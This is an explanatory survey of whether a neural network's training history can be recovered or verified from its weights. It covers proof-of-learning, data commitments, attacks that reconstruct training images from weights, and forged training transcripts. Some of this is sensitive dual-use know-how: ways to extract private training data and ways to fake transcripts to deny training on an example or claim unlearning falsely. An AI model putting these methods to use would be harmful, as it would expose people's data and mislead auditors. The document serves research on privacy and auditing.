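# Reconstructing or verifying a model's training history from its weights

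## What a training history is and what can be asked about it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values by repeatedly adjusting them using examples. A model's training history is the account of how its weights got their values: their starting values, the training data and its order, the training settings, and whether the developer began from an earlier model.

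Developers seldom publish that account in full. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, the public and policymakers know little about how most of the advanced models are developed, partly because companies protect trade secrets. Outsiders can often access the finished model much more easily, by downloading it or querying it as a service. This raises the questions of how much of the history an outsider can work out from the weights, and how a developer who gives a truthful account of the history can prove it to someone with no reason to believe it.

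### From random numbers to a finished model

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, describe as follows. Each weight starts at a random value, typically a draw from a distribution centred on zero. Training then goes in steps. At each step the program takes a batch, a small random sample of the data, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. It also computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

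W_i = W_{i−1} − η × (gradient of the loss on batch i, taken at W_{i−1})

W_i stands for all the weights after step i, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the effect of a batch depends on every batch before it. Training on the same data in a different order generally produces different weights.

During a long training run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The *Glossary* of NTIA, a US government agency, counts checkpoints as model weights, along with the weights of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on additional data, for instance to make a general model better at reading X-rays. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The two methods leave quite different evidence. A fine-tuned model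 has its parent's weights with small changes, while a distilled student may share no weights with its teacher. According to *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning also preserves the base model's internal representations, whereas distillation passes on only the teacher's input-output behaviour, and the student's internals differ.

A full history then has to cover:

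- the starting weights;
- the data;
- the order in which training used the data, batch by batch;
- the settings, such as the learning rate, the random seeds and sometimes the exact hardware and software;
- the parent model, if there was one, in which case the parent's final weights are the starting weights and the parent has a history of its own.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "training transcript" for a training history that the trainer writes down and hands over with the checkpoints. Even a perfect transcript does not let anyone reproduce the weights exactly, because hardware noise makes two runs of the same steps produce slightly different results.

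### A model with a single weight

Most of the difficulties already appear in a model with one weight, w, which starts at 0. Training on an example x applies the update w ← w + 0.5(x − w), which moves w halfway towards x. This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 and a loss of ½(x − w)². Suppose the data are 2, 4 and 6.

| Order of the data | Weight after each step |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2.5, **4.25** |
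| 2, 6, 4 | 1, 3.5, **3.75** |
| 4, 2, 6 | 2, 2, **4** |
| 4, 6, 2 | 2, 4, **3** |
| 6, 2, 4 | 3, 2.5, **3.25** |
| 6, 4, 2 | 3, 3.5, **2.75** |

Each of the six orders gives a different final weight, so someone who knows the rule, the start and the three numbers can tell from a final weight of 4.25 that the order was 2, 4, 6. The final weight is x₁/8 + x₂/4 + x₃/2, so the last example counts four times as much as the first. Real language models show a weaker effect of the same kind. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models memorize later training examples better than earlier ones, and that someone who already has the data and their order can detect the difference.

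If the training data are unknown, different histories can produce the same final weight. A single step on 8.5 also ends at 4.25, as do three steps on 6, 6 and 4, or one step of fine-tuning on 6 from a parent model with weight 2.5. Choi and colleagues point out an even simpler fake, which is to claim that the final weights were the "random" starting weights. A checker who reran any of these histories would get exactly 4.25, because there is only one equation for three unknowns. The toy case shows only that ambiguity is possible. How much remains at full size is an empirical question, since a real network has billions of weights to constrain the answer but also a vast amount of training data to account for.

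Checkpoints help a great deal if the trainer recorded them honestly. Solving the update rule for x gives x = 2 × (new weight) − (old weight), so the checkpoints 0, 1, 2.5, 4.25 yield the data 2, 4, 6. But a trainer who wanted to claim the data were 6, 6, 4 could write down 0, 3, 4.5, 4.25 instead, which also follows the rule and ends at the same weight.

### With the trainer's help and without it

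In cooperative verification, the trainer is a prover who wants to convince a verifier. The trainer keeps logs during training and gives a transcript to the verifier, who reruns parts of it. Proof-of-learning, a protocol introduced by Jia and colleagues, works this way. The verifier cannot routinely rerun all of the training. Choi and colleagues observe that a government doing so would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. The verifier therefore has to rerun a sample or find checks that need less computing power.

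A forensic investigator gets no such help and must work from the finished model or its outputs. With open weights, the investigator can download every number and run the model at will. With query access, the investigator can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to each word. Kuditipudi and colleagues also consider a case with even less access, in which the investigator has only some text and suspects that a certain model produced it. The investigator may still have good records of their own. For example, a developer that suspects a competitor of running a copy of its model knows exactly how it trained the original but lacks the competitor's cooperation.

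*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that proof-of-learning requires saved training transcripts, which most models already in circulation lack. For those models, only the other approach is available.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) separate the question "was this sample used?" from "was it not used?" They built a tamper-evident log, tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters, that lets a cooperating trainer answer both. Without a log, it is much harder to show that a sample was not used. An investigator looking at 4.25 might find evidence that some particular number was used, but can hardly rule out 8.5.

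### Hashes and commitments

Cooperative schemes depend on cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A trainer can therefore publish a dataset's hash as a commitment to the data while keeping the data secret. If a verifier later demands the data, the trainer has to produce exactly that file, since any other would give the wrong hash.

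Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the idea to the traffic in and out of a data centre. An auditor stores only hashes, then picks some at random and asks for the data behind them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1%, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however many records there are. Most proposals to spot-check a training run use the same calculation and share the same weakness, which is that a trainer who falsifies only a handful of steps out of a million will probably escape detection.

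A commitment proves that a file has not changed since a certain date, but not that anyone trained on it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer could similarly show an auditor a clean dataset after training on a different one. In the toy model, a trainer could commit to 2, 4, 6, train on 8.5, and present a final weight that matches the commitment. Choi and colleagues try to prevent this by computing the random seed from the hashes of the data and a random number that the trainer chooses. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Altering a single bit of the dataset changes both, so a trainer who does this can steer towards a weight chosen in advance only by trial and error.

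A hash of the weights themselves can identify only an exact copy. *Training Leaves Traces* notes that the hash stops matching after any modification, so even one step of fine-tuning prevents identification.

### What a statistical test can establish

Forensic evidence mostly comes as a probability, described in the terms of hypothesis testing. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' example, Alice trained a model and suspects that Bob's service uses it. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation, that Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

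Suppose Alice shuffled her three numbers at random, got the order 2, 4, 6, and ended with a weight of 4.25, and Bob's weight is also 4.25. If Bob's weight has no connection to Alice's training, the probability that her shuffle would match it is at most 1/6, because each of the six possible orders gives a different weight. A p-value of 1/6 is too weak to establish a connection. With ten numbers there are 3,628,800 possible orders, and if they also all give different weights, the probability of a chance match is below one in three million. Real models can't be expected to match exactly, so the general method uses a score, such as the correlation between the order of Alice's examples and the likelihood that Bob's model assigns to them. Alice computes the score for the true order and for many random reshuffles. If the true order scores higher than all of 999 reshuffles, the p-value is 1/1,000.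 The test assumes only that Alice shuffled her data at random.

Two further numbers describe how a test performs over many cases. The false positive rate is how often it gives a yes when the true answer is no. The true positive rate, or power, is how often it gives a yes when the true answer is yes. Neither rate is the probability that a particular accusation is correct. Suppose a developer trained on 10 of 1,000 books, and a test has a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 50%. The test flags about 5 of the 10 books and about 10 of the other 990, so about two thirds of the accusations are wrong. It also misses about half the books the developer used, so a negative result from a test with low power is only weak evidence that a book wasn't used.

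### Who wants to know

Jia and colleagues had two users in mind. One is the owner of a stolen model, who needs to convince a court or another legal body. The other is a developer who spreads training over other people's machines and wants to be sure that those machines did the work. Licence terms can also depend on which model a product uses. Kuditipudi and colleagues give the example of Meta, which requires products that use its Llama 3 models to acknowledge it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American firms accuse Chinese rivals of copying, while prominent US developers build products on Chinese open models. Disputes about which model was derived from which are therefore likely to become more common.

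Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer trained on their work. US courts have not settled whether such training is lawful, according to Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026), but a claimant has to show use before the law matters much. This is difficult because outsiders can rarely see the training data, according to Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026). Under a bill that the French Senate adopted on 8 April 2026, a court would presume use wherever some indication "makes such use plausible", in the wording that Music Business Worldwide quotes, and the developer would have to show otherwise. The National Assembly's group presidents left the bill off the agenda for a June session, as ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly* recounts, so rights holders still bear the burden of proof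 and rely on the EU AI Act's duty of transparency about training data. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) objects that the bill would require developers to prove they did not use a work, which it calls impossible. That objection is fair for a developer who kept no records, but less clearly so for one who logged the whole training run.

Regulators have a broader interest in training histories. Choi and colleagues argue that an auditor who knows the training data can test for the dangerous abilities it would produce, but that a developer with something to hide can falsify a self-reported list of that data. They expect the problem to be worse between states, which may not believe each other's statements about military systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accordingly lists logged weight snapshots, which a verifier can replay, among the possible tools for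 checking a treaty.

There are competing views about how much any of these people can hope to learn. One is that a finished model's weights contain a recoverable record of its training data, and that better methods will recover more of it. Another is that the same weights fit many histories, so no inspection of them can identify the true one. A third is that a history can be trusted only if somebody recorded it during training, in a form that the trainer could not rewrite afterwards.

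## The view that weights keep a recoverable record of their data

The best evidence for this view is that researchers have computed training images from a network's weights alone. The toy model's single weight gave too few equations to do this, but a network with millions of weights gives millions of equations, and for some kinds of network the theory of training gives their exact form.

### How examples end up in the weights

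*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. Such a network computes a number f(x; θ) from an input x and its weights θ. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, and the network classifies it correctly if its margin, y × f(x; θ), is above zero. The loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

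Training therefore goes on changing the weights even after the network gets every example right. The theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by some factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. In these networks larger weights mean larger margins and a lower loss, so the weights grow without limit while the ratios between them settle down. How hard each example pushes on the weights is roughly proportional to e^(−margin). As all the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margin come to push far harder than the rest. In the end the weights are, apart from their overall scale, a sum of those examples' contributions:

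θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

Here ∇f(xᵢ; θ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, computed at training example xᵢ. The coefficient λᵢ is never negative and is zero for every example whose margin is not the smallest. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, had already proved that training with infinitely small steps leads to weights of this form. The equation is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

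The equation does not show the order in which training used the data, because a sum is the same in any order. Examples with a zero coefficient add nothing to the sum, so they cannot be recovered from it either.

### Searching for the images

An attacker who has θ can compute ∇f for any image. Haim and colleagues begin with candidate images made of random noise, at least twice as many as there are training images. They label half of them +1 and half −1, and give each a random coefficient. Gradient descent then changes the pixels and the coefficients, while θ stays fixed, to make this quantity as small as possible:

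‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖²

One penalty discourages negative coefficients, and another discourages pixel values outside the normal range. The attacker needs to know only an upper limit on the number of training images, because the coefficients of surplus candidates can go to zero.

In a first test, the training data were 20 points on a circle, and the search found all 20. The main experiments used 500 images, either handwritten digits from MNIST or small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and trained for a million passes over the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the 500 images contain about 1.5 million unknowns. There are about 4.1 million equations, one for each weight.

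A hundred searches with different settings produced 100,000 candidates for each network, including dozens of slightly noisy but recognizable copies of training images. An older method, which looks for the input that most strongly triggers a class, produced only blurry mixtures. But Haim and colleagues identified the successes by comparing the candidates with the real training set, which an attacker could not do.

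Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the attack to networks with more than two classes. They measured similarity with SSIM, a score that is 1 for identical images, and counted anything above 0.4 as a good reconstruction. They got 40 good reconstructions from a two-class network and 101 from a ten-class network, each trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Their explanation is that with more classes, more images lie close to a boundary between two of them, so more images have a nonzero coefficient.

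The original attack worked well only if the first layer started with unusually small weights, because otherwise even a million training passes left the network too far from the limit that the theory describes. Buzaglo and colleagues also removed this requirement by using weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every weight towards zero. When training with weight decay converges, the gradient of the loss balances the decay, so the weights again equal a weighted sum of the examples' gradients. This argument doesn't require endless training, and it works for other loss functions too. With weight decay, they recovered images from networks with ordinary starting weights and from a small convolutional network, a type on which the 2022 attack had failed.

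Larger training sets made recovery harder. The attack recovered all 10 training images from networks with more than 50 neurons per layer. When the training set had 500 images, it recovered at most 8% of them, even with 1,000 neurons per layer. It still recovered some images, at lower quality, from a network 10,000 neurons wide trained on 5,000 images.

### How many weights it takes

*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the whole training set becomes recoverable once the number of parameters p is well above d × n, where n is the number of training examples and each example consists of d numbers.

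Their theory concerns the random features model, a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained and the first keeps its random starting weights. The first layer turns an input x into a list of p features, φ(x), and the output is the sum of these features weighted by θ, the second layer's weights. Each training step adds multiples of the training examples' features, φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), to θ. If θ starts at zero, it is exactly a weighted sum of those feature lists after any number of steps.

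The first theorem assumes an attacker who knows every weighted sum that the training features can form. If this attacker finds n candidates whose features can form all the same sums, then every candidate must be close to a real training example, provided that p is well above dn and the first layer's activation function (the formula each neuron applies to its input) is suitably nonlinear. A second theorem rules out that the candidates are all copies of one example, but only for n = 2. A real attacker knows just one of the sums, θ, so the practical method looks for candidates whose features can combine to give θ. Iurada and colleagues observed that this method leads to the real data but did not prove it.

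In their main experiment, they trained such models on 100 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of frogs and 50 of trucks, which makes dn 307,200. The models could fit the labels perfectly once p passed 100, but the reconstructions became accurate only when p exceeded roughly 307,200. At ten times that number, the method returned all 100 images, and they looked the same as the originals. With another random seed, some came back as photographic negatives, because the model's activation function leaves the sign of an image ambiguous.

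The rule also held for ordinary networks in which every layer learns, with two changes. The threshold depends on the number of last-layer weights, and the attacker needs to know the last layer's starting values, because the training examples determine only the change from them. Two-layer networks and deep residual networks trained on 10 images both showed the threshold. The attack also recovered 100 images in ten classes from a larger two-layer network with 4dn last-layer weights. With ten outputs, such a network needs a hidden layer of about 123,000 neurons and some 380 million weights in total, which is very large for a training set of 100 small images.

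Iurada and colleagues suspect that nobody can recover the full dataset below the threshold. Weights of fixed precision hold a number of bits proportional to p, while the dataset takes up a number of bits proportional to dn. Later measurements on language models have made the estimate for weights more exact. A few unusual examples might still be recoverable.

### A proof for wide networks

The missing proof for the practical method came in May 2026, from Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*. Their attack requires Δθ, the difference between the final and the starting weights, and searches for inputs and coefficients that minimize

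‖Δθ − Σ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖²

A proof for the random features model shows that if the network is wide enough, any exact solution very probably contains a close match for every training example. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only infinitely wide networks. The proof assumes that training has fully converged and that the search finds the true minimum, which is not certain in practice. It also assumes that all examples have the same known length as vectors, that no two coincide, that each has a coefficient clearly different from zero, and that the activation function is bounded, which excludes the popular ReLU function.

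The theorem also requires a width far above dn. Its formula divides the sum of the coefficients' sizes by a lower limit on each of them, then raises the result to the fourth power. This ratio is at least n, so for 100 images that factor alone is at least 100 million. The theorem therefore shows that recovery is possible in principle, but the evidence for recovery at smaller widths is still experimental.

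Reconstruction needs less width when the examples all lie in a subspace of r dimensions, because r then replaces d in the formula. An attacker can find this subspace from the total change in the first layer's weights, since without weight decay every update to those weights is a combination of training inputs. When Tansley and colleagues tested this on 100 synthetic examples of 60 numbers each that lay in a 30-dimensional subspace, restricting the search to the subspace roughly halved the width required. The restriction also improved results on sets of 10 and 100 CIFAR-10 images, and the method still worked reasonably well on networks with five layers.

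### Other datasets that satisfy the same equations

All of this work relies on the assumption that inputs which solve the equations are the training data. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is often false for the KKT attack.

Their argument uses a property of ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. As long as a change to an image switches no neuron on or off, ∇f changes in direct proportion to the change in the image. Two training images x₁ and x₂ with the same label and the same active neurons therefore satisfy

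λ₁∇f(x₁) + λ₂∇f(x₂) = (λ₁ + λ₂)∇f(x̄)

where x̄ is their weighted average, (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂). Replacing both images with the average leaves the total unchanged, so the altered dataset solves the equation just as well. The same step in reverse splits one image x into two, x + αν and x − αν, for any direction ν and any distance α that switches no neuron.

In a two-layer network, the two halves of a split training image can be arbitrarily far apart if some direction ν is perpendicular to every training image. Each first-layer neuron's weights are a combination of training images, so ν is also perpendicular to the weights, and moving an image along ν doesn't affect any neuron. Refael and colleagues prove that such false datasets exist at any distance from the true one. The false images have the same margin as the real ones, so knowing the margin doesn't help an attacker. A perpendicular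 direction always exists when there are fewer images than values per image. For example, 500 CIFAR-10 images leave at least 2,572 of the 3,072 dimensions unused. The small training sets that make the attack feasible therefore guarantee that it has false solutions. Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns doesn't reveal this, because many of the equations are redundant.

However, most of the distant solutions are not possible images, because moving far along ν produces pixels darker than black or brighter than white. An attacker who knows that the data are images can reject those solutions. Refael and colleagues tested what happens without such knowledge. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started searches from candidates at various other distances. Every search ended with nearly the same score, between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions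 were worse the further the starting distance was from 1. They also added a constant, unknown to the attacker, to all the pixel values of CIFAR-10 training images. With a constant of 0.5, the results vaguely resembled a few training images. With a constant of 5, the attack failed completely, and the results looked like averages of several images, as the theory predicts.

Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training protects the data. When a network satisfies the equations only approximately, with an error ε, the distance over which their theorem guarantees a split in an unused direction grows as 1/ε, so the false solutions extend further as training reduces the error. But Haim and colleagues had found in their experiments that more training improved the reconstructions. Both can be true because the theorem describes which solutions exist, not which one a search will find when it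 starts from noise of about the right scale, so extra training is not a reliable defence.

### Replies to the objection

An attacker nearly always knows what kind of data a model takes, and the normal range of pixel values is well known. That range rules out distant splits but not merged images, since the average of two photographs also has valid pixel values. Iurada et al. and Tansley et al. impose the stricter condition that all candidates have the same length. This blocks merging and splitting, because the average of two different points on a sphere lies inside it.

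There is also newer evidence from two of the people who raised the objection. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, ran the attack without any penalty for results that don't look like images. They compared networks trained with three optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight updates. Each optimizer leads to its own version of the KKT equation. The 30 best reconstructions for each network, all trained on 500 images, had these average SSIM scores:

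| Optimizer | MNIST, two classes | CIFAR-10, two classes | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SGD (stochastic gradient descent) | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Adam | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The scores for Muon are above the 0.4 threshold for recognizable reconstructions, so the title "No Prior, No Leakage" is too strong as a general statement. Adding three penalties that encode knowledge of images still raises the MNIST score for Muon considerably, to 0.66. Reconstruction without the penalties also uses some prior knowledge as Refael and colleagues defined it, because they included the scale of the starting noise.

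The low scores for Adam matter more for this view, since Adam has long been a standard choice for large models. In the idealized theory, Adam's version of the equation depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs, and gives far fewer constraints than there are unknowns. Habani and colleagues say this does not formally guarantee privacy, and a different attack might do better.

Whether the equations have a single solution also depends on the activation function. In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. If the power is 1, the equations determine only one weighted sum of the training examples. If it is 2, they determine only a weighted sum of products of the examples' entries. If it is 3 or higher, they determine every example at the smallest margin, provided that the examples are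 linearly independent and have length 1 and that the network is wide enough. For the third power and examples with d entries, the network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, or about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 images. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, which keep some of the ambiguity of the first power because they behave linearly until a neuron switches.

Shen and colleagues also saw the ambiguity in practice. When they ran the original attack on a network trained on 500 images, the score kept improving, but the reconstructions got closer to the training images at first and then drifted away. An attacker sees only the score, so they wouldn't know when to stop. Replacing a stuck candidate with two slightly different copies during the search reduced the problem.

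### What training never used

More generally, nobody can recover information about the data that training did not store in the model. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives the example of a straight line fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The result is y = x, but the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the same line, so nobody can tell from the line which pair produced it.

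Wynne's own attack targets Bayesian models, which learn a probability distribution over the parameters (the posterior) instead of a single best set. The attacker has samples from the posterior and looks for made-up data, with a weight on each point, that would produce the same distribution. The method compares the slopes of the two distributions' logarithms at the sampled parameters, using integration by parts to avoid needing the real data. Wynne shows that matching the distributions amounts to matching the averages of data features determined by the model.

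A posterior can reveal more about the data than a best fit does. The two pairs of points give the same line but different degrees of certainty about where it crosses the vertical axis, so posterior samples would distinguish the pairs. But with hundreds of points, the posterior of a straight-line model would reveal only a few totals, such as the sums of x and x². A neural network's weights depend on many more features of its training data, which is why individual images can sometimes be recovered from the weights.

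### Where the conditions hold

So far, the view holds for small training sets. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), the KKT attacks work only for up to a few thousand examples and mostly on simple networks. The dn rule may explain this limit. The full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, or about 154 million numbers, so a two-layer network with ten outputs would need about 15 million hidden neurons, and some 47 billion weights, to reach the threshold. Haim and colleagues left text data for future work, as did Buzaglo and colleagues.

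The methods of Iurada et al. and Tansley et al. also need the starting weights. A cooperating trainer can supply these, or the random seed that generated them. An investigator with only the finished model usually cannot get them unless the developer fine-tuned a published model. Fine-tuning also tends to use much less data than the original training, which makes fine-tuned language models good candidates for text recovery. The KKT attack does not need the starting weights, but it requires the model to have been trained either for an extremely long time or with weight decay.

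Finally, the attacker has to know what the data should look like. This is the easiest condition to meet, since someone who suspects that a developer used a particular image already has that image. *ImpMIA* tests which examples from a given pool best fit the KKT equation, so it doesn't have to search through all possible images.

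## The view that the same weights fit many histories

The toy model's honest checkpoints revealed the data, 2, 4 and 6, because each step used a single number. If each step instead took a batch of two numbers and moved the weight halfway towards their average, the same checkpoints would show only that the three averages were 2, 4 and 6. The first batch could have been 1 and 3, or 0 and 4, and checking the weights could not show which.

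Real training also averages gradients over batches, and Thudi, Jia and colleagues based their argument for this view on that averaging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Each update depends on the average gradient of a batch, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average. When they do, neither the final weights nor a complete series of checkpoints determines the data. Shumailov and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who controls only the order of the training data can slow or even stop learning by choosing examples whose average gradient approximates the one the attacker wants.

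### Forgeability

A training transcript records the checkpoints and the batch used at each step. A true transcript can be altered by keeping every checkpoint and replacing the batches with ones from a different dataset. The altered transcript is valid with tolerance ε if rerunning each step from its recorded checkpoint, with the new batch, ends within a distance ε of the next recorded checkpoint. The tolerance is needed because even rerunning a step with its original batch gives a slightly different result. In Thudi and colleagues' definition, dataset D′ forges dataset D if every transcript that D can produce from given starting weights has a valid altered version with batches from D′. The two datasets are forgeable if each forges the other.

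With a tolerance of zero, two datasets are forgeable if and only if they can produce the same sequences of weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) distinguishes this exact forgery from approximate forgery, which leaves a small error, and notes that the substitute batch can differ in size from the original.

The main theorem says that large batches make forging possible. Suppose D and D′ are independent random samples from the same source. At given weights, the update from a single example has some mean μ and some total variance σ². The average over a batch of b examples has the same mean, but its variance is only σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a batch's update lies at least ε away from μ is at most

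q = σ²/(bε²)

Two batches that are both within ε of μ are within 2ε of each other, so one can replace the other. If D′ has n batches, the original batch and at least one of these are close enough to μ with probability at least (1 − q)(1 − qⁿ). A forger needs this to hold at every step, so the theorem's bound is this expression raised to the power of the number of steps, and then of the number of possible transcripts. As b grows, q goes to zero and the bound goes to 1, for any tolerance.

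For batches of realistic size, the guarantee is much weaker. If q is 1%, one step succeeds about 99% of the time, but the guaranteed probability that all 1,000 steps succeed is only about 0.004%. Raising that probability to 99.9% requires a q of one in a million, which means batches 10,000 times larger. Halving the tolerance requires batches four times larger. Thudi and colleagues also prove that a forger who can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data can extend almost any dataset into one that can be forged from a completely separate dataset. However, no real developer has unlimited data, and the proof doesn't show what the forged data would look like.

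A forger usually wants to hide one example and needs to replace only the batches that contained it. Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small image classifier trained on MNIST digits, by searching random batches of the remaining training data for substitutes. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights was about 10⁻⁶ in all 100 trials. Batch size had the largest effect, and larger batches reduced the distance by several orders of magnitude. Swapping individual examples afterwards reduced it only slightly. Even when all the substitutes came from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance stayed below 10⁻⁴.

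### Why an audit of unlearning has to look at the procedure

Machine unlearning removes an example's influence from a trained model, for instance when a person invokes the right to be forgotten under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the example. Approximate unlearning takes much less compute because it only adjusts the existing weights, bringing them close to those that retraining would have produced.

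Approximate unlearning is usually defined as successful if training without the example could have produced the resulting weights. If a forged training transcript that omits the example leads to the current weights, they already meet this definition, and the owner can truthfully report success without changing them. In the simplest case, two people contribute the same photograph and one of them withdraws it. No one can tell from the weights whose copy the developer used.

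An owner's proof of retraining has a similar problem. The owner could hand over a transcript in which the example never appears, and a verifier could rerun the steps. But the owner also has the true transcript of the original run, and can edit the few batches that contained the example while keeping all the checkpoints. Thudi and colleagues stress that proof-of-learning was designed for a different situation, in which a thief has only the final weights and must invent a whole transcript. Attacks in that situation have their own literature.

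Thudi and colleagues conclude that no property of the weights, or of the checkpoints, can prove unlearning. An owner can prove only that they ran a particular procedure, and only if the procedure allows outside scrutiny while it runs. This also applies to unlearning methods with mathematical guarantees, since an auditor still has to confirm that the owner used the method. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which proves that a given calculation used given inputs. They add that this would not be enough by itself, because an owner could work out the forged batches from the first run and then perform a verifiable second run on them. An auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

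The conclusion is sound for formal proof, but weights can still provide evidence about unlearning. If a model can still recite a passage that its owner claims to have removed, that is good evidence against the claim, although failure to recite it would not prove removal.

### Using a forged transcript to deny membership

A model's owner can use the same method to dispute a claim that the model was trained on a particular example. Membership inference tests estimate whether an example was in the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how the owner can respond with a "proof of repudiation", a forged training transcript that leads to the same model without the disputed example. This defence works even when the claim is correct, so it is a separate problem from the false positives that such tests produce.

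Kong and colleagues made the process about a thousand times more efficient by reusing forged batches for many examples. They could then produce valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the MNIST training images and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They counted two models as equivalent if a membership test gave the same answers on both, so the forged transcript did not have to give identical weights. The repudiations held up against five standard tests, including two designed to keep false positives rare.

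The method fails for outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data, and Kong and colleagues prove that it must fail for them in linear models. It may therefore not help in a dispute over an unusual photograph or a distinctive piece of writing. Even when a repudiation is available, an owner who did train on the example can produce one, so it casts doubt on the accusation without showing that the accusation is false. It casts that doubt only if the verifier accepts errors as large as those in the forgery.

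### Whether other histories exist

The view combines three claims that need different evidence: that other histories fit the same weights, that someone can find them, and that their data look like ordinary data.

The theorem shows that the first claim is true for approximate forgeries with large enough batches. For exact forgeries, it depends on the batch size and the network. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a fully connected classifier no two different examples, each belonging to a single class, give the same gradient. In the first layer, this is because the gradient for each neuron's bias (a constant added to its input) is an error signal δ, and the gradient for each of its weights is δ times an input value. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the input. With batches of one, checkpoints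 can therefore identify the data, as they did in the toy model.

Larger batches allow exact forgeries under some conditions. Suppose a batch has b examples of d values each, and the first hidden layer has h neurons. A forger who adds a small change to each example has d × b values to choose. If the changes leave the input to every first-layer neuron unchanged, which takes h × b equations, nothing in the later layers changes either. The changes must also cancel out in the first layer's gradient, which takes another h × d equations. When d × b is greater than h × (d + b), there are more values than equations, so there are infinitely many solutions. For 32 MNIST digits of 784 pixels each and a network with 8 hidden neurons, there are 25,088 values to choose and only 6,528 equations. But if the first layer is at least as wide as the input, the condition fails for every batch size, so the proof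 does not cover such networks.

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, challenged the claim. They proved that exact forgery is impossible at a given training step if the checkpoint meets certain conditions, which anyone can check efficiently. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. In a summary of a talk on this work, Baluta compares unforgeability to the collision resistance of a hash function and proposes using the test in copyright disputes. However, Suliman and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only existing forging methods, which take substitute examples from the rest of the training set, so it leaves open whether examples from outside that set would work.

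### Whether anyone can find them

The dispute is over how much error a verifier should accept, since all sides agree that the known searches through real data leave some. Baluta and colleagues argue that it should accept none. Computer arithmetic is deterministic, so an honest step should reproduce exactly when rerun with the original random seeds, software and hardware, and any difference is a sign of cheating. They also found that small errors grow during training until the final models are observably different. The verifier doesn't see this growth when it checks a forged transcript, because it restarts each check from a recorded checkpoint.

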